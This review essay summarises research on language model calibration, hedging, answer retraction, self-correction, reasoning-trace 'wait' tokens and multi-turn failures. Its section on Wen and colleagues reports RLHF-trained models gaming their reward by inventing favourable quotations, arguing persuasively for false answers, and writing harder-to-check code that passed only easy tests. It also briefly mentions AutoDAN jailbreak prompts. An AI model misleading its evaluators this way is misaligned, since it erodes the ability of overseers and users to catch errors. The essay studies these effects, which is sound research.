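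*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model trained from scratch on Classical Chinese, with no tuning. The test covered 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones, such as Emperor Taizong ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire, and 92 that combined a real event with a fictional detail. The study measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step. Perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

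The model's words didn't reflect this. Its continuations contained phrases such as "it is not known" or "I have not heard" 8.3% of the time for familiar prompts and only 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a convention in the training texts, where officials often begin with a humble formula like "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model had learned where such phrases usually appear, whether or not the speaker had any doubt.

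Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 8.3% and 3.5% is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of doubt. A claim that a scholar demonstrated "the art of flying" at an imperial examination may raise perplexity because the phrase is odd, as well as because the claim is false. But the main pattern wasn't limited to one model. Chen and colleagues tested eight untuned models, including GPT-2, in three languages. Six had higher perplexity on invented history than on real history, and none of the eight expressed more doubt about the invented history.

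Chen and colleagues conclude that a model needs explicit training, such as RLHF, to learn to say "I don't know". Their experiments support part of this, since none of the small models they tested could do so without such training. But they didn't tune any of the models, so they didn't show that RLHF would teach a model to do this. Training with the reward model in Zhou and colleagues' study would have made a model less likely to say "I don't know".

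### Stated percentages

Preference tuning affects numerical confidence too. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer common-sense questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They compared public models before and after preference tuning, using one pair built on Llama 3 and one on Llama 2. The earlier versions gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-tuned versions gave mostly high ones, whether their developers had used DPO or PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

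Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward models favored high stated confidence. They took pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models, in which people had preferred one answer to the other, and added a random confidence score to each answer. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had a high score and a good one had a low score, the reward models rated the bad answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

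The effect on the tuned models is less clear than the rise in calibration error that Leng and colleagues describe. In their own training runs, they compared models before and after ordinary PPO on six tests, with and without written working. For Llama 3, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral-7B without written working, it rose on five of the six tests, by less than 0.02 each time.

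Much of the fall for Llama 3 came from better answers. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives the last column here:

| Llama 3, before and after PPO | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, with working | 54.8% → 73.9% | 0.437 → 0.257 | 98.5% → 99.6% |
| Common-sense questions, direct answer | 71.8% → 76.4% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 92.6% → 93.7% |
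| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, direct answer | 41.1% → 46.5% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 87.3% → 89.0% |

Implied confidence rose in all twelve comparisons, but by at most about two percentage points, because the model already expressed near-certainty before preference tuning. Its ECE improved because it answered more questions correctly, while its confidence did not fall. So preference tuning can't be the only source of inflated percentages, and a falling ECE doesn't mean that a model has learned to express doubt.

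A variant of the experiment gives better evidence about the reward model. The prompts in ordinary PPO training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model could not influence those scores directly. In the variant, a quarter of the single-message prompts did ask for one. When Llama 3 answered common-sense questions without showing its working, its ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.17 after ordinary PPO, and the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.51. On a set of science questions, the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Once the biased reward model could score the percentages, they carried almost no information about which answers were right. Leng and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model, which improved calibration in most of their tests.

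### More convincing wrong answers

A model that argues well can sound confident without using a confident phrase or a high percentage. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators, who could also read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

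Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated careful judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on the general preferences of chatbot users. After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. Evaluators became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the rate at which they accepted the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward.

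In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked code. After training, the share of faulty programs the students accepted was 18.3 percentage points higher. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for. In the reading task, the model had learned to select or invent favourable quotations and to build consistent arguments for false answers.

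The study by Wen and colleagues shows that readers can come to see a model's answers as more reliable when the answers are no more accurate. It doesn't show that the models expressed less doubt, because it didn't measure hedging. The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. But people who compare answers for preference training often work quickly too, and if they make the same errors, the next reward model will learn to favour answers that seem more reliable than they are.

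### Refusal, neutrality and doubt

Safety tuning can make a model sound more cautious without making it express more doubt about facts. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may be able to answer correctly. A model that presents both sides of a political dispute may be avoiding a judgement, whether or not it is unsure of the facts. Neither response tells the user that a particular claim might be wrong, as "I'm not sure when that treaty was signed" does. A tool that looks for cautious wording may confuse all three kinds of response.

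OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. This reward teaches a model how to handle risky requests, but the model could learn that without getting better at indicating which of its factual claims are unreliable.

In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) studied neutrality by asking seven models whether 205 national and ethnic groups should have basic human rights. Using a definition from political science, they counted a response as hedged if it mentioned an opposing view without strongly refuting it, whether or not it expressed uncertainty. In four of the models, the rate of hedging depended significantly on which group the question named.

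In one of the study's examples, a model is asked whether members of one group should have the right to return to their country, and it says yes. Asked the same about another group, it replies that the question involves complex historical, ethical and political considerations, and lists arguments on both sides. Both replies cite the same article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the caution in the second doesn't look like a gap in the model's knowledge of the law. The study compared finished models, so it can't show whether safety tuning, preference tuning or the pretraining text caused the difference.

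Tomani and colleagues found that a tuned Llama 2 model's hedges are much better at marking unanswerable questions than wrong answers. Tuning raised the AUROC for unanswerable questions from 0.69 to 0.75 but did not improve it for wrong answers. With a suitable cut-off, the hedge count caught about half of the unanswerable questions while flagging 10% of the answerable ones. A user who sees these hedges could reasonably assume that the model also hedges when its answers are likely to be wrong, and so trust its unhedged mistakes.

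On AutoDAN, a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, the smallest Llama 2 model gave a safe reply 9.0% of the time as a base model and 92.5% of the time after RLHF. The tuned model's token probabilities separated its safe replies from its unsafe ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for the base model. The hedge count scored 0.41, so hedging in the wording did not help identify unsafe replies.

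Tomani and colleagues interpret this as greater awareness of uncertainty about safety, but the wording and length of refusals may explain part of it more simply. Refusals tend to be short and use stock phrases, so a tuned model gives them a high probability. The score adds up over all the tokens in a reply, so a long harmful answer would look more uncertain than a short refusal even if the model gave every token in both the same probability.

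Meta used RLHF to make Llama 2 both more helpful and safer. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model on the same preference data and add safety examples for only one of them. They could then compare how often each copy hedges on harmless factual questions and how well those hedges match its errors. Neither Tomani and colleagues nor Javed and colleagues ran this comparison. Their results support a distinction between caution and factual doubt, but they don't show that safety tuning reduces expressed uncertainty.

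### Models released in 2026

Most of the direct before-and-after comparisons use models from 2024 or earlier, with at most about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Developers have since changed their training methods, and leading models now usually reason before they answer. There is little evidence on whether these changes have fixed the problem.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which documented how RLHF affected calibration, for the finding that tuning can hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. They also checked more recent reports, including the one for GPT-5.5, and found that none documented this effect. They cite earlier studies in which the stated confidence of tuned models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities, so a model that is overconfident on one measure may not be overconfident on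 another.

Gemini 3 Flash was poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam in Kumaran's tests, which shows that models can still be severely overconfident on hard questions. But those tests covered only the finished model. To tell how much of the error came from preference tuning, researchers would need to give the base version the same questions, and companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release the base versions of their leading models.

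## Do models take back their own wrong answers?

Ordinary chat models rarely take back a wrong answer unprompted, even when they can answer a follow-up question that exposes the mistake. Earlier studies also found them unreliable at spotting their own errors when asked to check. Reasoning models backtrack much more often, but many of the phrases that look like second thoughts appear after the answer has settled.

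### Continuing after a wrong answer

Yang and Jia tested whether models retract wrong answers without being prompted, using two types of questions that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." The other names a parent and asks for their famous child.

A model can't be expected to take back an error it can't recognise. The researchers therefore asked each model separate questions about its answer, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. They then gave the model the original question again, with the wrong answer as the beginning of its own reply, and let it continue. It could stop there, add details or take the answer back. They did the same with right answers to see how often the models wrongly rejected them.

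A larger model judged each continuation and agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples. It counted any statement that conflicted with the question's requirements as a retraction, even without an apology. Yang and Jia then calculated two scores:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all wrong answers}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all answers retracted}}$$

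| Model | Birthplace questions: recall | Precision | Parent questions: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.015 | 0.88 |

When these models retracted an answer, the answer was usually wrong, but they failed to retract most of their wrong answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama's scores imply that it retracted 155 of 601 wrong answers and 17 of 601 right ones.

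The rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Llama's recall on the birthplace questions rose to 0.46 when the question began with "Can you name", and fell to 0.06 when it ended with "Just name one." That last instruction may have made the model less likely to write anything after the name. Size also seems to matter, since a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a recall of 0.53 on its own set of birthplace questions.

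Stopping early explains some of the missed retractions. The smaller Llama model ended its sentence or its reply immediately after the name in 74% of the birthplace examples. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, recall rose from 0.26 to 0.57. But the same change made no real difference on the parent questions, and Qwen's recall on the birthplace questions was only 0.11 even though it almost never stopped after the name.

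### What the activations show

A model might fail to retract a wrong answer for two obvious reasons. Its activations might represent the answer as wrong even though its output doesn't show this, or the activations might represent the answer as correct.

To distinguish these, Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions, half of them right and half wrong. Each probe learned to use the activations just after an answer to predict whether that answer was right. None of the training examples involved retraction. They call the probe's score the model's "belief", though it only describes a pattern in the activations and doesn't imply that the model has beliefs as people do.

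When Yang and Jia applied the probes to the models' own answers, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly but predicted retraction much better. Models tended to retract answers with low scores and keep those with high scores, whether or not the answers were true. Yang and Jia conclude that a model usually fails to retract a wrong answer because it internally treats the answer as correct at that moment, even though it can state the contradicting fact when asked a separate question.

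A different probe in the same paper, trained on Llama's own answers to the birthplace questions, classified answers as right or wrong with 82% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information about correctness that the belief score missed. Some of that information may be specific to this set of questions, but the result makes it hard to conclude that the model had no internal sign of its error.

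### Steering a model towards retraction

A probe can only show a correlation, so Yang and Jia also changed the activations directly. For each layer *l* of the network, they subtracted the average activations after wrong answers from the average after right answers. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference at the last token of a new answer:

$$v_l=\bar h_l^{\,\text{right}}-\bar h_l^{\,\text{wrong}},\qquad h_l'=h_l\pm\alpha v_l$$

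Here *h* stands for the activations and α sets the strength of the change. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of their answers, while pushing them towards "right" almost eliminated retractions. In one example, a model had named Sterling K. Brown as a television actor born in Johannesburg. After its activations were pushed towards "wrong", it said that he wasn't from there and offered Sharlto Copley instead.

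This steering didn't help the models choose which answers to retract. Judging from the scores on the birthplace questions, Llama took back about 93% of its wrong answers and 87% of its right ones. The experiment shows that this pattern of activations can control retraction, but a useful system would also need a way to determine when to apply it.

The researchers then looked at how the change affects later text. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention combines information from earlier tokens. Each earlier token *j* has a weight *wⱼ*, which determines how much it counts, and a value vector *uⱼ*, which carries the information. Attention adds them up as

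$$\sum_j w_j u_j$$

Steering could make the model attend more to its answer or change the information that later tokens receive from that answer. To test both, Yang and Jia copied either the attention weights or the values from a steered run into an unsteered one. With "is" added after the name, Llama's recall on the birthplace questions was 0.57 without steering. Copying the weights raised it only to 0.59, while copying the values raised it to 0.98, about the same as full steering. On the parent questions, copying the values raised recall from 0.14 to 0.56, compared with 0.82 for full steering. Steering therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the answer, although the values don't account for the full gain on the parent questions.

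Steering also helped with school mathematics, but the benefit is harder to interpret. The researchers took 188 wrong solutions by Llama and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each. Steering towards "wrong" around that token led to the correct final answer in 38% of them. Steering towards "right", which should have discouraged correction, still led to the correct answer in 18%. Some of the improvement may come from disturbing the solution near the error. The method also relied on a stronger model to find the mistake.

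### Uncertainty is a poor predictor

A model might seem most likely to retract answers it is uncertain about. In an appendix, Yang and Jia tested this with Llama on the birthplace questions. They used three measures of uncertainty and calculated how well each predicted retraction:

| Measure | AUROC for retraction |
|---|---|
| Average entropy of the tokens in the answer | 0.518 |
| Share of five sampled answers that differ from this one | 0.533 |
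| Entropy across the five sampled answers to the question | 0.505 |

All three measures were close to chance at predicting retraction. An answer that appears once in five samples has an uncertainty of 0.8 on the second measure, but the model was hardly more likely to retract it than an answer that appears every time. The belief score was a much better predictor, which is possible because disbelief differs from uncertainty. A low belief score means that the activations resemble those after a wrong answer, not that several answers seem about equally likely.

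Five samples give only a rough measure of uncertainty, and the test covered one small model. Yang and Jia also excluded wrong answers that the model couldn't recognise as wrong when asked separate questions, and uncertainty may matter more for those. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model with more internal uncertainty will automatically be more likely to take back an answer.

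### Training a model to judge each answer

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama on examples in which the phrase "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" followed each name. On new birthplace questions, recall rose from 0.26 to 0.85, while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

| Llama 3.1 8B, birthplace questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers retracted, out of 601 | 155 | 508 |
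| Right answers retracted, out of 601 | 17 | 142 |

The published precision and recall imply that the fine-tuned model caught 353 more errors but wrongly rejected 125 more right answers. That might be a good trade when someone will check the draft, but not when a user can't tell which retractions to trust. On the parent questions, training raised recall from 0.15 to 0.90 and precision from 0.77 to 0.90.

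Some of the improvement may come from the format. The fine-tuned model has to give a verdict after every name, whereas the original could stop without giving one, and adding "is" had already raised the original's recall to 0.57 on the birthplace questions. But the belief scores also matched correctness more closely after training, so the model had learned more than the format. The original steering directions still worked, and steering the fine-tuned model towards "right" reduced its recall on the birthplace questions from 0.85 to 0.28.

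The researchers came close to this result without fine-tuning the model. They used the correctness probe, which was 82% accurate, to decide which way to steer each answer, and reached a recall of 0.74 with a precision of 0.81.

These experiments covered short factual answers rather than unstated assumptions, and mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models were also trained and tested on the same kind of question.

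### When someone asks for a check

Asking a model to check its answer gives it another chance to find a mistake, but no new evidence about where the mistake is. Researchers call correction without such evidence intrinsic self-correction. Huang and colleagues summed up the early findings in the title of a 2024 conference paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Tyen and colleagues reached a narrower conclusion the same year: models couldn't find reasoning errors but could correct them when told their location.

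Self-Correction Bench (Tsui, 2025) compares how models handle the same errors in their own output and in text from someone else, which separates the difficulty of an error from the effect of who made it. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies that found models correcting errors from outside while failing to fix the same errors in their own output. A lack of knowledge can't explain this difference, since the model can correct the error when it comes from outside.

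One plausible explanation is that training contains more examples of an assistant correcting a user than of an assistant correcting itself mid-reply. Another is that once a model has written something, it is more likely to continue with text consistent with it. The comparison alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Stronger models may not be better at fixing the errors they still make. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a study by Li (2026) that divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. Li found that weaker models fixed a higher share of their own errors than stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that stronger models' remaining errors are deeper and harder to correct.

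Simple arithmetic shows why checking can also lower a strong model's accuracy. Let *a* be its accuracy before the check, *f* the share of wrong answers it fixes and *h* the share of right answers it spoils. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a'=a(1-h)+(1-a)f$$

The check helps only if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. This means (1 − *a*)*f* must be greater than *ah*, where *a* is the starting accuracy, *f* is the share of wrong answers fixed, and *h* is the share of right answers spoiled. A model that spoils 5% of its right answers must fix more than 7.5% of its wrong answers to improve if it starts at 60% accuracy, and more than 95% of them if it starts at 95%. A high rate of changed answers is therefore a poor sign of successful self-correction unless researchers also count the right answers that the model abandoned.

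The wording of the request can affect both rates. "Find the mistake in your answer" implies that there is one, so a model may change a right answer. To avoid this, the critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific factual or logical mistake. The prompt also forbids the model from writing a new answer at this stage, which separates finding an error from fixing it.

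Outside feedback changes the problem because it adds information. If a script crashes, the error message shows that something is wrong even if the model's own reasoning contained no sign of it. Kim and colleagues express the value of an observation *o* as the amount it reduces uncertainty about the right answer *Y*, given everything in the context *s* so far:

$$I(Y;o\mid s)=H(Y\mid s)-H(Y\mid s,o)$$

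A request to "check again" contains no information about *Y*, so any benefit has to come from the text the model writes in response. A test result or a search result can provide information that the model couldn't have produced alone. Kim and colleagues leave experiments with outside observations to future work.

### Second thoughts in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and then return to an earlier step. Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correction in these passages. In a reactive correction, the model revises a faulty step after writing a contradiction or a failed check. In a proactive correction, it questions an earlier step although nothing has visibly gone wrong.

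One study compared six Qwen models without special reasoning training with four reasoning models on competition mathematics, and used GPT-5 to find solutions that went wrong but recovered and reached the right answer. The ordinary models each produced between 10 and 44 such solutions out of 4,800, while the reasoning models each produced between 622 and 755. Proactive corrections made up 22–35% of the reasoning models' recoveries and were rare in the ordinary models.

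Proactive doubt was usually mistaken. On average, only 24.4% of these doubts appeared in a wrong solution, with a range of 15.8% to 37.3% across the four models. A model can recheck a correct step and keep it, so a mistaken doubt isn't necessarily harmful. Kim and colleagues argue that even an unreliable warning is useful for errors that never produce a visible contradiction, since nothing else would make the model recheck its work.

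They also tested whether inserting an expression of doubt could help a model correct a wrong solution. They took wrong solutions from two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of their length, and had the model continue. In some runs, they first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right." Around 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer, even though the phrases didn't identify the error. Without a phrase, the model sometimes reached the right answer when it continued from an early cut, but almost never from the 90% mark.

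This shows that words of doubt can trigger useful checking, but not that they revealed the model's own uncertainty, because the researchers chose the words and inserted them only into solutions they knew to be wrong. The experiment also didn't include correct solutions, so it can't show how many of them the same phrase would have turned into wrong ones.

Training models not to express doubt lowered their scores in one study. Kim and colleagues told models to solve problems without expressing uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct solutions. On AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 24 correct answers to 13, and a Qwen3 base model with 8 billion parameters fell from 5 to 1. The training solutions came only from problems that the models could solve without expressing doubt, so the models may also have learned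 to treat hard problems like easy ones, which could account for part of the fall.

Some reinforcement learning may unintentionally reduce phrases that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". In a case study on AIME 2025, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training with GRPO, a common algorithm for tasks with checkable answers, markedly reduced these phrases. A training method that also scored confidence during the reasoning kept them at roughly the base model's rate. The study counted phrases, so it can't show how many of the lost ones would have led to a correction.

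### When "wait" changes the answer

When a model writes "wait" while reasoning, it may be changing direction or checking an answer that is no longer likely to change. To tell which, researchers have to measure what the model would answer at each point.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this by cutting off a reasoning trace after each sentence and forcing the model to answer immediately. Let *pᵢ* be the probability of its preferred answer after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary *i*\* is the sentence with the largest increase in that probability:

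$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Suppose the probabilities after six sentences are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94. The boundary is the fourth sentence, where the probability jumps by 0.58. A "wait" in the third sentence could have helped produce the jump, but one in the fifth did not change the answer.

The researchers tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often accounted for most of the change. The boundary came after 43–68% of that model's reasoning tokens, depending on the task, but after only 13–23% in a Gemma 4 model. Gemma therefore often wrote more than three quarters of its reasoning after its answer had settled. Words that suggest hesitation remained frequent in these later passages.

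In many traces, gpt-oss-20b made one or more confident guesses before the boundary, with an average probability of 0.69, and later abandoned them. These traces were more than twice as long as those in which the model went straight to its final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to include the same wrong guesses, which suggests that these were common steps toward a solution rather than random errors.

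*Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly distinguishes a "rethink", which comes before the jump in the answer's probability, from a "recall", which comes after it. A rethink typically begins "Wait, but in this case" and explores an alternative, while a recall typically begins "Wait, but let me double-check" and restates or verifies the answer. Readers can't see the jump, so the wording gives them only a hint of which one they are reading.

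The finding that later doubts don't change the answer partly reflects how researchers locate the boundary. They look back over a trace already knowing its final answer. If a late "wait" had led to a different answer, the largest jump would probably have come after it, and the boundary would have moved. Changing the text on each side of the boundary gives more informative evidence.

On AIME 2025 problems, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

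| Numbers altered | Only before the boundary | Only after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison isn't quite even. In the "after" condition, the model could still use the intact reasoning from before the boundary. It had no undamaged copy to use in the "before" condition, because the researchers had removed everything after the boundary. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers.

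A practical test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained small probes to detect the boundary from the model's activations, and used them to stop the reasoning soon afterwards. This removed up to 55% of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. If late checks had regularly corrected wrong answers, stopping early should have reduced accuracy more.

Kim and colleagues offer a theory that fits this division between early and late doubt. They assume that each expression of doubt reduces uncertainty by at least δ, as long as uncertainty is still above some level η. If doubt appears with a probability of at least ρ at each step, the expected number of steps *T* needed to reach that level from a starting uncertainty *H₀* is limited by

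$$E[T]\le\frac{H_0-\eta}{\rho\,\delta}$$

The limit is 360 steps if uncertainty starts at 2 bits, the target is 0.2 bits, and each step has a 5% chance of doubt, which reduces uncertainty by 0.1 bits each time. Once uncertainty is below η, the theory no longer predicts any benefit from doubt. But the proof assumes that early doubt is informative, and that assumption needs evidence.

### Settling on a wrong answer

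Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, found that a model's preference can settle on a wrong answer before the answer appears. They gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no problems, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and asked for a few lines of working before the verdict. At each token, they compared how probable the model made each possible verdict:

$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no})$$

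A positive δ favours "yes" and a negative one favours "no". The researchers counted the model as committed from the first point where it gave its eventual answer a share of at least 88% and did not switch sides between then and the verdict. In the four main versions of the task, this point came on average 17–31 tokens before the verdict appeared.

On the hardest version, which asked whether one sum was greater than another, the model got 54 of 64 problems right. In eight of the ten wrong runs, it had settled on the wrong answer an average of about 19 tokens before stating it. A stable preference therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The problems were very simple and had a fixed format, and the gap between settling on an answer and stating it was shorter when the researchers used templates that made the start of the answer easier to identify.

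An early wrong choice could make later signs of uncertainty misleading. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in models from five families. They trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from signals such as how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. In some cases, the classifier worked better with only the first few hundred tokens than with the whole reasoning trace. They call these committed failures, because the useful signals come early and the rest of the reasoning obscures them. In persistent failures, uncertainty continues to build and the whole trace is most informative.

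They classified 14 of 23 combinations of model and task as committed and 9 as persistent. The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weaker than these counts suggest. The early tokens' average advantage was only 0.013 on PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier picks out failures. The researchers also counted a combination as committed when its best early stretch beat the whole trace, so the classification largely guaranteed their finding that the early stretch was better in all 14 committed cases.

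The distinction would matter most for methods that compare repeated answers, because these methods miss a mistake that a model makes every time. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 answers per question for three models on graduate-level science questions. Agreement between answers predicted errors much better than the uncertainty within a single answer (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42). Adding the uncertainty signals to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but the sample was too small to rule out chance for any one model. Repeated answers were useful even for the model in the committed category.

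### Whether a settled choice can still move

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b chose moves in a small grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. The researchers forced it to choose a direction at many points in its reasoning. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred direction never changed.

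Across 1,276 decisions, the model committed to a choice at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after its preference had switched six times on average. When the researchers could also identify an explicit choice in the text, the preference almost always settled before that choice appeared, typically by 523 tokens. Okcu and colleagues describe the process as gradual, whereas Scalena and colleagues found a single large jump in mathematics. The difference may come from the task, since several moves in a grid can be almost equally good.

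When the model switched moves, it usually hadn't corrected a factual mistake. The researchers also asked it about the current state of the grid, such as whether a wall blocked a particular direction. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of these reports changed only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all the reports stayed correct. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall was in the way but still chose to move into it.

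New text could still change a settled preference. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct, then forced it to choose immediately. When the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested move. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

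The model had kept these choices throughout its later reasoning, but one unsupported sentence often reversed them. Because the model had to choose immediately, the test can't show whether it would have returned to its original move after more reasoning. The model also received no evidence for the suggested move, so switching could just as easily replace a good decision with a bad one.

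## What happens to a wrong assumption after the user corrects it?

A user who adds a missing detail gives the model new evidence, which a request to check again does not. If the detail contradicts something the model assumed, the model has a reason to revise its work and the information to do so. Models usually respond to the new detail, but their later answers can still depend on the old assumption.

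### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives instructions over several messages instead of one. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into short pieces called shards. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the first shard, the user asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add the other details one at a time. A model given the rate and the target but not the melting would answer three hours. Once the user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour, the model has to change its answer to five hours.

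GPT-4o mini played the user and chose which shard to reveal next. On tasks with a definite right answer, the conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the shards ran out. This gave the split version an advantage, because the tested model could make several attempts and needed only one to be correct.

The study covered 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran each model ten times on each instruction, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, they put all the shards into a single message as a bulleted list.

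On average, models scored 39% lower with split instructions than with the original ones. One of the paper's charts shows 35%, but its full results come to 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on database queries fell from 97.3% to 43.8%. With the bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the wording of the shards explains little of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the others.

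Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and sent the pieces to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in separate messages. Both models became much less reliable when an instruction was split across just two messages, and splitting it further made no major difference.

A long exchange isn't harmful in itself, though. In a translation task, each message added two sentences of a German document and asked for a translation of everything so far. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored at least as high as when they received the whole document at once. The earlier translations don't have to change when a new sentence arrives, whereas the information about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

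The simulated user added details but never said that an answer was wrong, so these results concern assumptions that later details contradict, rather than explicit corrections.

### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. For each instruction, they took the scores *S* from the ten runs and calculated

$$A=P_{90}(S),\qquad U=P_{90}(S)-P_{10}(S)$$

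where *P*₉₀ and *P*₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. *A*, which they call aptitude, is roughly the model's score in its best runs. *U*, or unreliability, is the gap between its best and worst runs. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. The researchers conclude that models can mostly still do the tasks but succeed much less consistently.

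These measures are crude for tasks marked right or wrong. A model that solves a problem in seven runs out of ten scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, and so does a model that solves it in only three. The small loss of aptitude therefore shows that models still succeed some of the time, but they may succeed far less often than before.

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choice, to zero didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions, but with split instructions it was still 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting in practice, and a single different token in an early message can change the rest of the conversation.

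### Answering too early

Models often attempted a full answer before they had the information they needed. Laban and colleagues grouped the programming and mathematics conversations by when the model first attempted an answer. They could not make this comparison for the other four tasks because models too often answered immediately.

| First attempt at a full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
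| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

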